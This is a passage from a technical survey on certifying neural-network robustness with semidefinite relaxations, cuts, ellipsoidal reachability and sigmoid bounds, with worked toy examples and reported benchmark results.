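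For a hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves that the semidefinite bound is exact under either of two conditions. The first is that the reference input already produces an output within ρ of the target, which makes the distance zero. The second is that ρ < t_min/(2(1 + κ)) and each neuron's reference input differs from its target by less than t_min²/(2ρκ). Here t_min is the smallest target entry and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞, which is large when the rows of W are nearly dependent.

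The theorem is limited because its second condition requires every output within ρ of the target to have all its neurons switched on. The layer is then linear in that region, so the original problem is already convex. Zhang's experiments are stronger evidence. They used a convolutional MNIST network's outputs on other images as targets, which breaks the second condition whenever a target entry is zero. Over 1,000 instances, the share of exact solutions reached 100% with one layer and was 0% with two or more.

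### Why a second layer breaks exactness

Zhang explains the failure with the network ReLU(ReLU(y)). The second ReLU leaves its input unchanged, because that input is never negative, so the true distance stays the same. The relaxation changes, however, because **z** has to lie in a ball around t**e** when there is one layer, but with two layers **z** is itself the input of a ReLU and only has to satisfy the hyperboloid inequality.

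For a given **z**, the shortest distance from y₀**e** to a suitable **y** is ‖**z**‖ − y₀cos θ, where θ is the angle between **z** and **e**. If y₀ is negative, tilting **z** away from **e** lowers the second term. In the ball, a tilted **z** must also be noticeably longer, which can cancel the reduction. On the hyperboloid, it is hardly longer, so tilting usually shortens the distance.

In the example with t = 1 and y₀ = −1, the semidefinite bound was exact with one layer for every ρ below 0.5. The two formulas imply that with two layers it is not exact for any ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.4, the two-layer program returns about 1.43, while the exact value is 1.6.

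This argument shows that the ReLU constraints alone lose accuracy from one layer to the next. It does not establish how loose a program with good pre-activation bounds must be, because such bounds shorten the vectors in deeper networks and Zhang's program has none.

### Adding the triangle

A cut is an inequality that every real input satisfies but some matrices in the relaxation violate. Adding cuts never loosens the bound. For the toy network, the semidefinite program gives an upper bound of 2.414 on z₁ + z₂, while the true maximum is 2. Only one matrix reaches 2.414, called the toy matrix below. It is an equal mixture of two pieces, one at the input (1, 1) with outputs (1.707, 0.707) and its mirror image at (1, −1). A cut lowers the toy network's bound exactly when the toy matrix violates the cut.

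In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (2021), Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues added the upper side of each neuron's triangle as a constraint, which is linear in the first row of the lifted matrix. The resulting bound, LayerSDP, is never looser than the plain semidefinite bound or the triangle linear program. The plain semidefinite program is not guaranteed to be as tight as the linear program, and on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it verified fewer images at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04.

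The cut forces the output of an always-off neuron to be exactly zero, so its row can be removed from the matrix. The cut does not change the bound for the toy network, where both intervals are symmetric about zero, because each triangle allows an average output of up to 1.5 and the average in the toy matrix is only 1.207.

Batten and colleagues also split the large matrix into smaller ones. No constraint in the program involves the product of two neurons that are two or more layers apart. One PSD matrix for each pair of adjacent layers is therefore enough, provided that neighbouring matrices have the same entries for the layer they share, including the products within that layer. A theorem on sparse matrices guarantees that the missing entries can then be filled in to give one large PSD matrix, so the bound stays the same.

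A variant that takes less compute requires neighbouring matrices to match only on the neuron values, not on their products. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, this change reduced verified accuracy from 75% to 24%, close to the linear program's 21%. Most of the semidefinite program's advantage on this network therefore comes from requiring the products to match between layers.

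### Products of linear constraints

If two quantities are non-negative, so is their product, and the lifted matrix has an entry for every product. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, use this to generate cuts. Suppose that x is a neuron in one layer with l ≤ x ≤ u, and z is a neuron in the next layer with 0 ≤ z ≤ U. Then

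z(x − l) ≥ 0, z(u − x) ≥ 0 and (U − z)(x − l) ≥ 0.

Each inequality limits the entry for xz, which the plain program restricts only through the PSD condition and the ReLU equations. The group also includes inequalities formed by multiplying the upper side of one neuron's triangle by the output of another neuron in the same layer.

The number of cuts grows quickly, and two adjacent layers of 100 neurons already give 49,800. Lan and colleagues therefore keep only the products between adjacent layers and rank them by the size of the weight connecting the two neurons. They add the top 10%, solve the program, and move to the top 20% if the bound is still negative. For the two layers of 100 neurons, this leaves about 6,000 cuts. In tests on random networks with up to ten hidden layers, the first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement.

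With interval arithmetic for the pre-activation bounds, the cuts raised verified accuracy from 60% to 82% on the network with five hidden layers, and from 22% to 56% on one with eight. On one of the group's largest networks, which had about 1,000 neurons per layer, the cuts verified 82% at ε = 0.1, whereas a linear program verified nothing. The linear program is a weak baseline here, because the network was trained with interval bounds, and interval arithmetic alone verified 80%. On a second large network at ε = 0.3, the cuts verified 26%, which matches the attack upper bound, and interval arithmetic verified 22%.

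The toy matrix satisfies all of these product constraints, so adding them leaves the bound at 2.414. They tighten the relaxation when the intervals are informative, but they help little when the box is centred at zero.

### Forcing the spread to zero

Let **a** be the vector of neuron values in the first row of the lifted matrix, and let A be the block that contains their pairwise products. For a mixture of inputs, A − **aa**ᵀ is the covariance matrix, which measures how widely the neuron values spread around their average. A single input has no spread, so A = **aa**ᵀ. The PSD condition only requires A − **aa**ᵀ to be PSD, which allows any amount of spread in any direction.

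*A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) attributes the relaxation gap to the missing opposite inequality, which would require, for a direction φ, that the entry for (φ·**a**)² be at most the square of the average of φ·**a**. This condition is not convex, because the points on or below a parabola do not form a convex set. Over a known interval, however, the straight line through the parabola's two end points, called a secant, lies above the parabola and gives a valid linear bound. The verifier can also divide the interval and use a shorter, tighter secant on each part.

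In the toy matrix, x₂ has average 0 and average square 1. On the interval [−1, 1], the secant gives x₂² ≤ 1, which the matrix satisfies. If we split the interval at zero, the secants become x₂² ≤ −x₂ on the left half and x₂² ≤ x₂ on the right half. When the average of x₂ is 0, either bound forces the average square to be 0, not 1, so both halves exclude the toy matrix.

Ma and Sojoudi solve the semidefinite program, pick directions in which the solution spreads, and use a linear program to search for one inequality that holds on every part of the interval and excludes the current solution. They add this inequality to the program and solve it again, instead of solving the halves separately. The bound converges to the exact answer only as the number of divisions and the number of rounds both go to infinity. Finding the interval for each direction also requires solving two more semidefinite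 programs.

The experimental support is thin. The tests used small networks for Iris, a dataset with four inputs per example. On the network with five hidden layers, the program without the cuts already certified every example, so the comparison could not show a gain from adding them.

The same paper proves that the existing constraints already imply the cut obtained by squaring z − y, and concludes that multiplying linear constraints together only wastes time. The later gains on MNIST came from products that use interval bounds and link different neurons, which the argument does not cover.

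### One direction per neuron

There are infinitely many possible directions, but Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio find in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* that each ReLU needs only one. They write the ReLU equation z² − yz = 0 as a quadratic form in the neuron values, with y replaced by its weighted sum of the previous layer. The matrix of this form has at most one negative eigenvalue. Spread along the other eigenvectors can only make z² − yz negative, which the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y rule out. The relaxation is therefore exact if, for every ReLU, the spread is zero along the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue.

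For a neuron with incoming weights w, this direction is proportional to ay + z, with a = 1/(√(1 + ‖w‖²) − 1). For both toy neurons, a ≈ 1.366. The method bounds the range of ay + z, adds its secant, and solves the program. If the margin is still not positive, the method finds the neuron with the largest violation, splits that neuron's range in half, and solves the program on each half. With unlimited splitting, this branch and bound converges to the exact margin. On the toy network, the secants alone exclude nothing, but one split on the first neuron removes the toy matrix from both halves.

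Three papers report verified accuracy on the same two MNIST networks, with five and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The papers use the first 100 test images and pre-activation bounds from symbolic methods, which are tighter than those from interval arithmetic.

| Method | Five hidden layers | Eight hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack upper bound | 91% | 86% |
| Triangle linear program | 21% | 18% |
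| Plain semidefinite program | 52% | 22% |
| With triangle cuts (LayerSDP) | 75% | 35% |
| With eigenvector constraints and splitting | 80% | 47% |
| With products of linear constraints | 90% | 70% |

The products gained more than the eigenvector constraints, although only the eigenvector method can reach the exact answer in principle. Lan and colleagues report about 1,400 seconds per image on the smaller network, compared with about 1,000 for LayerSDP, which suggests the method had time for few splits. The paper on products lists ε values of 0.026 and 0.015 for the two networks, while the other papers use 0.026 for both, so the 70% in the last row may be for an easier problem.

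All the methods do worse on deeper networks. Going from five hidden layers to eight lowers the attack upper bound by five points, but lowers the plain semidefinite program's result by 30 points and the LayerSDP result by 40.

### An exact convex program

The spread of a matrix is harmless if every piece of the mixture is a real input. Brown and colleagues use this to write verification as a convex problem with no relaxation gap. Their program uses the split form, in which each neuron has a positive part p and a negative part q, and it rests on two families of matrices:

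- A matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of pieces vvᵀ in which every entry of every v is non-negative.
- A matrix is doubly non-negative if it is PSD and all its own entries are non-negative.

Every completely positive matrix is doubly non-negative. The converse holds for matrices with up to four rows, but some larger doubly non-negative matrices cannot be written as BBᵀ, where B has only non-negative entries.

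The exact program minimises a linear function over completely positive matrices. Its constraints come in pairs. For every linear equation c·v = b, such as the one that links two layers through their weights, the program also contains the squared equation, which sets the entry for (c·v)² to b². To see why both are needed, let piece k have the vector v_k and the first entry ξ_k, where the squares of the ξ_k add up to 1. Then

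Σ (c·v_k − ξ_k b)² = b² − 2b·b + b² = 0,

so every term is zero and each piece satisfies the equation by itself. Inequalities such as the limits of the input box become equations with the help of slack variables, which measure the distance to the limit and must be non-negative.

The ReLU condition works in a similar way. When the pieces are non-negative, their products pq cannot cancel, so the zero entry for pq means that every product is zero. Each piece is then a real forward pass of the network, up to scaling, and the bound is exact.

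The formulation puts all of the difficulty into a single condition, which researchers can then relax. Verification is still hard, because even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. A known hierarchy of semidefinite programs approximates the completely positive matrices more and more closely, but each level takes more computation. The lowest level replaces the completely positive matrices with the doubly non-negative matrices.

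### Why non-negative entries matter

The extra condition rules out the toy matrix. At the input (1, 1), the values entering the two neurons are 2 and 0, and the piece has outputs 1.707 and 0.707. The negative parts q = z − y are therefore −0.293 and 0.707. A real negative part is never below zero, but the plain program constrains only the average over both pieces, which is 0.207 for each neuron. The product q₁q₂ is −0.207 in both pieces, and so is its average. The doubly non-negative relaxation forbids this negative entry, and its bound is strictly below 2.414.

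Lan and colleagues had considered this inequality in their paper on products but left it out, reasoning that the PSD condition implies it. That is true when both factors belong to the same neuron, because squares are non-negative, but the toy matrix is a counterexample for two different neurons.

Brown and colleagues also prove that if the program represents linear inequalities by slack variables and paired equations, non-negative entries imply the product of any two of those inequalities. Once the interval bounds are in the program in this form, adding their products as separate cuts is unnecessary.

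The group removed one family of constraints at a time from the doubly non-negative relaxation and tested the result on the same 100 small random networks where the 2018 program was never exact. Without the constraint that entries be non-negative, the relative error ranged from 243 to 51,000, which makes the bound useless. Without the squared equations for the weights, it ranged from 63 to 40,000. Removing the linear input constraints weakened the bound least.

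These figures exaggerate the loss for a practical verifier, because the reduced programs had no hidden-layer bounds. Earlier semidefinite methods, which do use such bounds, had much smaller errors on the same networks. But the full relaxation was often exact, and its median gap was orders of magnitude smaller than those of the 2018 program and LayerSDP.

### (DNN)²: the relaxation as a thin factorisation

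The doubly non-negative relaxation is a large semidefinite program, with separate variables for positive parts, negative parts and slacks, plus one inequality for every matrix entry. To reduce the computation needed to solve it, Zhang and colleagues, in *(DNN)²* (August 2026), replace the matrix with YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. Others had already applied this technique, called Burer–Monteiro factorisation, to the plain program. A matrix with n rows then needs 2n variables instead of roughly n²/2, and YYᵀ is automatically PSD.

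The problem is then no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum. A local minimum can lie above the relaxation's true minimum, and even above the network's true margin, so a verifier cannot use it as a sound lower bound without proof that it is global.

The proof of global optimality uses multipliers, which are weights on the constraints. The matrix S is the objective matrix minus the weighted constraint matrices. If the multipliers satisfy the usual optimality conditions at Y and S is PSD, then no matrix in the relaxation has a smaller objective than YYᵀ. For the plain program, the multipliers are unique under a mild condition, so solving one linear system gives S, and checking whether S is PSD determines whether YYᵀ is optimal.

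The non-negativity constraints break this procedure because many of them hold with equality at once, which makes the multipliers non-unique. The solver may return multipliers that give an S that is not PSD, even when other valid multipliers would give one that is. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid multipliers for those that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S. If this maximum is non-negative, the bound is certified. If it is negative and the relaxation meets a standard regularity condition, the solution is not optimal.

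The experiments used random networks with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and the group compared each bound with the exact answer from a mixed-integer solver:

- On the networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the factorised bound matched the exact answer in 95% of verification queries, and the certificate confirmed each of these cases.
- In a wider test with 100 networks for each size, the doubly non-negative relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances. The factorised solver found its optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the size.
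- Most of the factorised bounds stayed within 10⁻⁴ of the exact answer even on the wider and deeper networks, where the plain program's bounds loosen.
- The certificate never approved a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of queries the bound was exact but the certificate search ran out of time.

These results show that the remaining error on such networks comes almost entirely from local minima rather than the relaxation. The group suggests adding columns to Y whenever certification fails. This is a standard remedy for the plain program, but there is no theory yet for the non-negative case.

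The evidence on scale is weaker. The group timed the solvers on networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs, with all weights equal to 1 and a single point as the input region. A direct solver ran out of memory at k = 11, when the network has only 143 values in total. The factorised version was slower on the smallest networks, but its time grew far more slowly. The timings exclude the certificate, which the group computed with a semidefinite program as large as the one the factorisation avoids, so a certified bound does not yet scale better than the direct method. Any valid multipliers with a PSD matrix S would be enough, so a faster search for them could stop early. The group names this search as the remaining step.

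The accuracy tests used only small random networks with two inputs. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation is exact as often on larger, trained networks. It may not be, since every semidefinite method in the MNIST tests became less accurate as the networks got deeper. However, none of those methods had the full set of non-negativity constraints.

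## How can an ellipsoid enclose the outputs of a layer?

The semidefinite programs described so far each bound one number, the margin against a single wrong class. A verifier can instead compute a set that contains every possible output and use it to check all the wrong classes. The set can also serve as the input region for the next layer or, in a control system, for the next time step. Ellipsoids work well here because a linear layer maps an ellipsoid exactly onto another ellipsoid.

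### Linear layers add no error

Let E(c, P) be the ellipsoid of all points x with (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1. The vector c is its centre, and the matrix P sets its size and orientation. A layer that computes Wx + b maps E(c, P) exactly onto E(Wc + b, WPWᵀ). The largest value of a·x over E(c, P) is a·c + √(aᵀPa), so computing a margin over an ellipsoid needs no solver.

Boxes are less suited than ellipsoids to linear maps, because the image of a box may not be an axis-aligned box. The toy network's first layer, which computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, turns the unit disc into a disc of radius √2, which is still an ellipsoid. The same layer turns the box with sides [−1, 1] into a diamond of area 8, which interval arithmetic encloses in a box of area 16.

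This exactness has two limits. If the input region is a box of half-width ε in n dimensions, the smallest ball that contains it has radius ε√n, which is 28ε for an MNIST image. If a layer has more neurons than inputs, the new ellipsoid is flat in some directions, so P has no inverse and the formula that defines the ellipsoid no longer applies.

The activation function introduces further error. ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, which generally turns an ellipsoid into a different shape, so the verifier has to enclose the result in a new ellipsoid.

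### Quadratic constraints and the S-procedure

A quadratic constraint on an activation function is a quadratic inequality that every input-output pair of the function satisfies. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use such inequalities to describe components they cannot model exactly. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) applies it to neural networks in a method called DeepSDP. The method replaces the activation functions with their constraints, so anything proved for all values that satisfy the constraints also holds for the network.

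DeepSDP uses the lifted program's quadratic constraints on the input region and on each ReLU, including z² = yz. A box input therefore does not have to be enlarged to a ball first.

We can use the S-procedure to prove that a quantity f is never negative on the network, given other quantities g₁, g₂, … that are never negative there. It is enough to find weights τ₁, τ₂, … ≥ 0 such that f − τ₁g₁ − τ₂g₂ − … is a sum of squares. If a constraint is an equation gᵢ = 0, its weight τᵢ may have either sign.

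As an example, let y range over the unit disc in two dimensions and let z be the vector of the two ReLU outputs. Expanding the squares confirms that

1 − ‖z‖² = (1 − ‖y‖²) + 2(y·z − ‖z‖²) + ‖y − z‖².

The first term on the right is non-negative because y lies in the disc. The second is zero because of the ReLU equations, and the third is non-negative because it is a square. So ‖z‖ ≤ 1, and the unit disc encloses the outputs. The proof uses a weight of 1 on the input constraint and a weight of 2 on each ReLU equation.

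### The smallest ellipsoid as a semidefinite program

For a whole network, let ξ be the vector that lists the inputs, all the hidden outputs and the number 1. Every value entering a neuron is a weighted sum of entries of ξ, so each constraint has the form ξᵀGξ ≥ 0 for some known matrix G. The property to prove has the form ξᵀSξ ≤ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues look for weights that satisfy

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

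where M_in is the weighted sum of the input constraints, M_mid is the weighted sum of the activation constraints, and M_out is S. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the negative of the matrix is PSD. Multiplying by ξ on both sides gives a total of at most zero. The first two parts are non-negative on the network, so the third cannot be positive. The weights enter linearly, which makes the search a semidefinite program. With the same constraints, it is the dual of the lifted program of Raghunathan and colleagues.

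The choice of S determines what the program proves. To bound a linear combination of outputs, S expresses a·f(x) ≤ d and the program minimises d. To enclose the outputs in an ellipsoid, S expresses ‖Af(x) + b‖ ≤ 1, where A and b are also unknown. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to 1/det A, so the program minimises −log det A. A appears squared in S, which would make the problem nonconvex, but the Schur complement, a standard matrix identity, moves A into an extra block of rows and columns where it appears only linearly.

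DeepSDP can also link pairs of neurons. ReLU never decreases and never has a slope above 1, so any two neurons i and j, even in different layers, satisfy

(z_i − z_j)² ≤ (z_i − z_j)(y_i − y_j).

In the split form, with positive parts p and negative parts q, this inequality reduces to p_i q_j + p_j q_i ≥ 0. Brown and colleagues use a stronger condition, which requires each of the two products to be non-negative. The toy matrix from the previous section already satisfies the weaker inequality, so adding that inequality leaves the toy bound at 2.414. Fazlyab and colleagues likewise found that links across layers tightened their bounds but links within a single layer did not.

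In their main comparison, they computed upper bounds on the output of random ReLU networks whose ten inputs lie in a box with ε = 0.2. Each entry is an average over 100 networks, and lower is better.

| Hidden layers | Exact solver | DeepSDP | Lifted program of 2018 | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
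| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3,004.9 |

At five layers, DeepSDP's bound is 18% lower than the lifted program's and about one-fourteenth of the linear program's. DeepSDP took 165 seconds, the lifted program took 208, and the linear program took a negligible time. We can't tell how loose the bounds are for deeper networks, because the group reports exact answers only up to two layers. The networks had random weights.

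Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, link neurons more tightly. They start from a complete description of the quadratic constraints that a group of ReLUs satisfies. This description uses copositive matrices, which are matrices M with v·Mv ≥ 0 for every non-negative vector v. Testing whether a matrix is copositive is hard, so they allow only sums of a PSD matrix and a matrix with non-negative entries. This is the dual counterpart of the doubly non-negative relaxation, applied to small blocks of neurons to save computing time. They also fit quadratic constraints to smooth activations such as tanh.

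### A disc that becomes a quarter disc

In the unit-disc example, the outputs z fill the quarter disc where z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 and ‖z‖ ≤ 1, which has an area of 0.785. The smallest ellipse that contains it has an area of 1.22. This ellipse is centred at (0.354, 0.354), with semi-axes of 0.5 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.777 perpendicular to it. It touches the quarter disc at the three corners and at the midpoint of the arc.

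On this ellipse, z₁ + z₂ is at most 0.707 + 0.707 = √2, which is the exact maximum. The smallest box, with both outputs between 0 and 1, gives a bound of 2. But the ellipse has a larger area than the box (1.22 versus 1) and includes points with z₁ ≈ −0.30, which no ReLU can output. Each shape excludes points that the other allows, and their intersection has an area of about 0.80, almost the same as the quarter disc's. Later methods, including some fast bound-propagation methods, therefore use both shapes.

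The matrix inequality does not yield this ellipse. With only the ReLU constraints, the smallest ellipse guaranteed to contain the outputs is the whole unit disc, with an area of 3.14. As in the earlier chain of two neurons, the program allows an average output of zero with an average squared output of one. Adding the limits 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 shrinks the ellipse to the circle through the corners of the box. That circle has an area of 1.57 and bounds z₁ + z₂ by 2, the same as the box.

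The remaining looseness comes from the input constraint, which limits only the average of ‖y‖². The program therefore allows an even mixture of the inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0), for which this average is exactly 1, although (1, 1) lies outside the disc. The ellipse of area 1.22 has the origin on its boundary and excludes the output (1, 1) by a wide margin, so the mixture violates the ellipse's inequality on average.

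Maximizing z₁ + z₂ directly with the same program gives √2 with or without the extra limits. Minimizing an ellipsoid's volume balances its width across all directions, while a margin depends on only one direction.

### Random inputs

A worst-case guarantee needs a bounded input region, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) therefore uses confidence ellipsoids, which contain the random input with at least a chosen probability p. If the network maps such an ellipsoid into some set, the output lies in that set with probability at least p.

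For a Gaussian input with mean μ and covariance Σ, the ellipsoid is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ r², where r² is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. With two inputs and p = 95%, r is 2.45 standard deviations. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives r² = n/(1 − p), and r rises to 6.32.

The group tested networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, random weights and two outputs. The input had mean (1, 1) and variances 1 and 2. They computed the smallest output ellipse at the 95% level and plotted it against 10,000 sampled outputs. They reported no areas, so the test does not measure how tight the ellipses are.

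For deeper networks, the method can run one layer at a time, using each output ellipsoid as the next input region. No layer can be wider than the one before it, or the ellipsoid becomes flat. If a network has a wider layer, the method instead uses the single matrix inequality for all layers.

Confidence ellipsoids become very conservative as the number of inputs grows. With 784 inputs, r is about 29 standard deviations, but the noise along any one direction stays below 1.64 standard deviations 95% of the time. For a nearly linear network, a guarantee over the whole ellipsoid is therefore far weaker than the bound that holds with 95% probability.

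*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) replaces the probability of failure with the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction of outcomes. On a small control loop with three hidden neurons, its ellipses coincide with those of an earlier method that accepts only ellipsoidal inputs. The new method's advantage is that it also accepts polytopes as inputs.

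### Control loops

In a control loop, a network takes a system's state, such as a drone's position and speed, and outputs an action that changes that state. A safety proof has to cover many steps, and the set of states reachable after one step is the input region for the next.

Fazlyab and colleagues used DeepSDP to look for a region that the system never leaves. A starting set has this property if it contains every state the system can reach from it in one step. For an unstable system with two state variables and a controller with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, the largest box they found with this property limits each variable to ±0.65, compared with the system's own limits of ±5.

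*Reach-SDP*, by Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), tracks the reachable set over time for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the action. Real actuators have limits, so the method clips the network's output to the allowed range. Two extra ReLU layers can express this clipping exactly, so one matrix inequality can cover the whole time step.

- **Double integrator.** This system has two state variables, and the controller had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Starting from the box [2.5, 3] × [−0.25, 0.25], the method proved that every trajectory reaches a small box around the origin within six steps without breaking the state limits. It enclosed the reachable sets in polygons with eight fixed side directions.
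- **Quadrotor.** This drone model has six state variables, and the controller had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Starting from a small ellipsoid of positions and velocities, the method proved that the drone reaches a target region in ten steps, or one second. It enclosed the reachable sets in ellipsoids.

Hu and colleagues chose ellipsoids for the quadrotor because a polytope's side directions have to be chosen in advance, which gets hard in higher dimensions, whereas the optimisation finds an ellipsoid's orientation. However, each step adds error to that of the previous steps, and the paper does not compare Reach-SDP with other methods.

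Linear methods can greatly overestimate reachable sets in this setting. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, tested the linear method ReachLP on a loop with two state variables. Its sets were so much larger than the true ones that the method failed to show the loop is stable. The experiment did not include Reach-SDP, so it does not show whether ellipsoids would do better.

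### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network has a single hidden layer that feeds back into itself. Its hidden output z solves z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u), and in monotone equilibrium networks, a condition on W guarantees exactly one solution. Bound propagation has no sequence of layers to pass through, but the quadratic constraints barely change. The value y entering each neuron is now a weighted sum of the inputs and the hidden outputs.

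*Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) compares three certificates on an MNIST network of this type with 87 hidden neurons. The direct method bounds each margin with its own semidefinite program. The ellipsoid method finds one small ellipsoid around all ten scores and uses it to bound the margins. The Lipschitz method bounds how much the network can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The table gives verified accuracy on the first 100 test images.

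| Input region | ε | Attack upper bound | Direct | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ball | 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| ℓ∞ box | 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 24% |
| ℓ∞ box | 0.05 | 82% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ box | 0.1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ellipsoid method saves time, because one program of about 500 seconds replaces up to nine programs of about 150 seconds each. It is less accurate at ε = 0.05, where the direct method certifies 24 images and the ellipsoid method certifies none. This may be because, as in the quarter disc example, minimising the ellipsoid's volume does not minimise the error in the margin. For the ℓ2 ball, both methods match the attack upper bound, but a perturbation of that size is too easy to certify to show a difference between them.

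### Can enough flat sides do the same job?

A polytope with enough sides can approximate any bounded convex set as closely as we like, and in two dimensions curved sets are hardly needed. For example, adding the constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ √2 to the box around the quarter disc cuts off one corner and leaves an area of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the intersection of the box and the ellipse.

The number of facets a polytope needs to approximate a ball closely grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose a polytope contains the unit ball in n dimensions and lies inside a ball of radius 1.1. Every point on the outer sphere must then be on or beyond some facet. The points on or beyond any one facet form a cap that covers at most a fraction ½ · 0.417ⁿ⁻¹ of the sphere's surface, so the polytope needs at least 2 · 2.4ⁿ⁻¹ facets. This lower bound is more than 5,000 in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁸ in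 100.

Extra variables avoid this growth. A linear program can describe a polytope as the shadow of a simpler one in a higher dimension, and the shadow can have far more facets than the original. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used this to approximate the ball to within a factor 1 − ε with a number of inequalities proportional to n·log(1/ε). Their construction has two parts:

1. It splits the constraint x₁² + … + xₙ² ≤ 1 into a tree of constraints on pairs. Each has the form a² + b² ≤ t², where t is a new variable that passes to the next level of the tree.
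2. It approximates each of these by folding. Rotating the plane and taking an absolute value lays one half of a polygon on top of the other, so each fold doubles the number of sides and adds only a few inequalities. Ten folds give a polygon with 2,048 sides, which overshoots the circle by about one part in a million.

A linear program can therefore handle an ellipsoid with modest computation, but the PSD condition is harder to approximate with linear inequalities. In *On polyhedral approximations of the positive semidefinite cone*, Fawzi (2018) studies the set of n×n PSD matrices whose diagonal entries sum to 1. Fawzi proves that any polytope approximating this set to within a constant factor needs at least exp(c√n) inequalities, even with extra variables, where c is a positive constant that depends on the accuracy. The best known construction uses about exp(c′n) inequalities, for another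 constant c′.

Replacing one large PSD constraint with many small ones does not easily avoid this problem. *On Approximations of the PSD Cone* (2021) extends Fawzi's argument to approximations that use many k×k PSD constraints, and proves lower bounds on how many they need.

These theorems concern approximations that are good in every direction. A verifier needs a good bound in only one direction for each wrong class, and one well-chosen inequality can provide it, as z₁ + z₂ ≤ √2 does for the quarter disc. The difficulty is finding that inequality. For hidden layers, Khalife and colleagues fix a list of directions in advance and solve a semidefinite program for each to get an inequality. Their list includes each neuron's own axis, sums and differences of pairs of neurons, and the directions that the next weight matrix stretches most. The resulting inequalities form a polytope, which linear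 programs use to tighten the next layer's pre-activation bounds.

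## Do curved sets help for sigmoid, tanh and polynomial activations?

For ReLU, the semidefinite relaxation of a single neuron is never tighter than the triangle relaxation, and its advantage comes from constraining several neurons together. For smooth activations, we can also ask how small a convex set can enclose one neuron and what a verifier gains from these joint constraints.

The sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), and tanh are S-shaped, which means they are convex to the left of some point and concave to the right of it. The examples below use only the sigmoid because it is a scaled and shifted tanh, σ(y) = (1 + tanh(y/2))/2. As before, y is the value entering a neuron and z is its output.

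### The smallest convex set for one neuron

Suppose that y lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The upper edge of the smallest convex set around the graph starts at (l, σ(l)) and runs in a straight line until it touches the curve at a point t. From there it follows the curve to u. The touching point solves

σ′(t)(t − l) = σ(t) − σ(l).

If the solution lies beyond u, the whole upper edge is the straight line between the two end points. The lower edge is built the same way from the other end. Carrasco and Muñoz (2024) call this shape "secant-then-function" in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* and use it for every convex or S-shaped activation.

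On [−4, 4], the touching point is t ≈ 1.54, and the straight part has slope 0.145. At y = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, the set allows outputs between 0.40 and 0.60.

Part of the boundary is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes this set exactly. At the optimum of the relaxed problem, each neuron's values are at one point of its set. Because the problem is convex, replacing the curved edges with their tangent lines at that point leaves the optimum unchanged (under mild conditions). So for each margin, there is one upper and one lower line per neuron that give the same bound as the curved sets. The difficulty is finding these lines, since they depend on the margin.

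### Tangent lines with adjustable slopes

CROWN picks its lines by fixed rules. If the whole interval is positive, the curve is concave, so any tangent is a valid upper line and the line through the end points is a valid lower one. If the whole interval is negative, any tangent is a valid lower line and the line through the end points is a valid upper one. For intervals containing zero, CROWN finds the tangent points by binary search. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tuned two settings of this search separately for each input, which raised the lower bound on the network's output by 25% on average over the best earlier method.

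Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, made the slope itself adjustable. A tangent with slope α touches the sigmoid where σ′(y) = α, which rearranges to

y = ±cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1).

The positive solution gives an upper line, and the negative solution gives a lower line. For example, α = 0.1 gives y ≈ 2.06 and the upper line z ≤ 0.1y + 0.681. On [−4, 4], the useful upper slopes run from 0.018, the slope of the curve at y = 4, to 0.145. The α-sig method tunes the slopes within this range, as α-CROWN does for ReLU, so it can reach the smallest convex set for each neuron.

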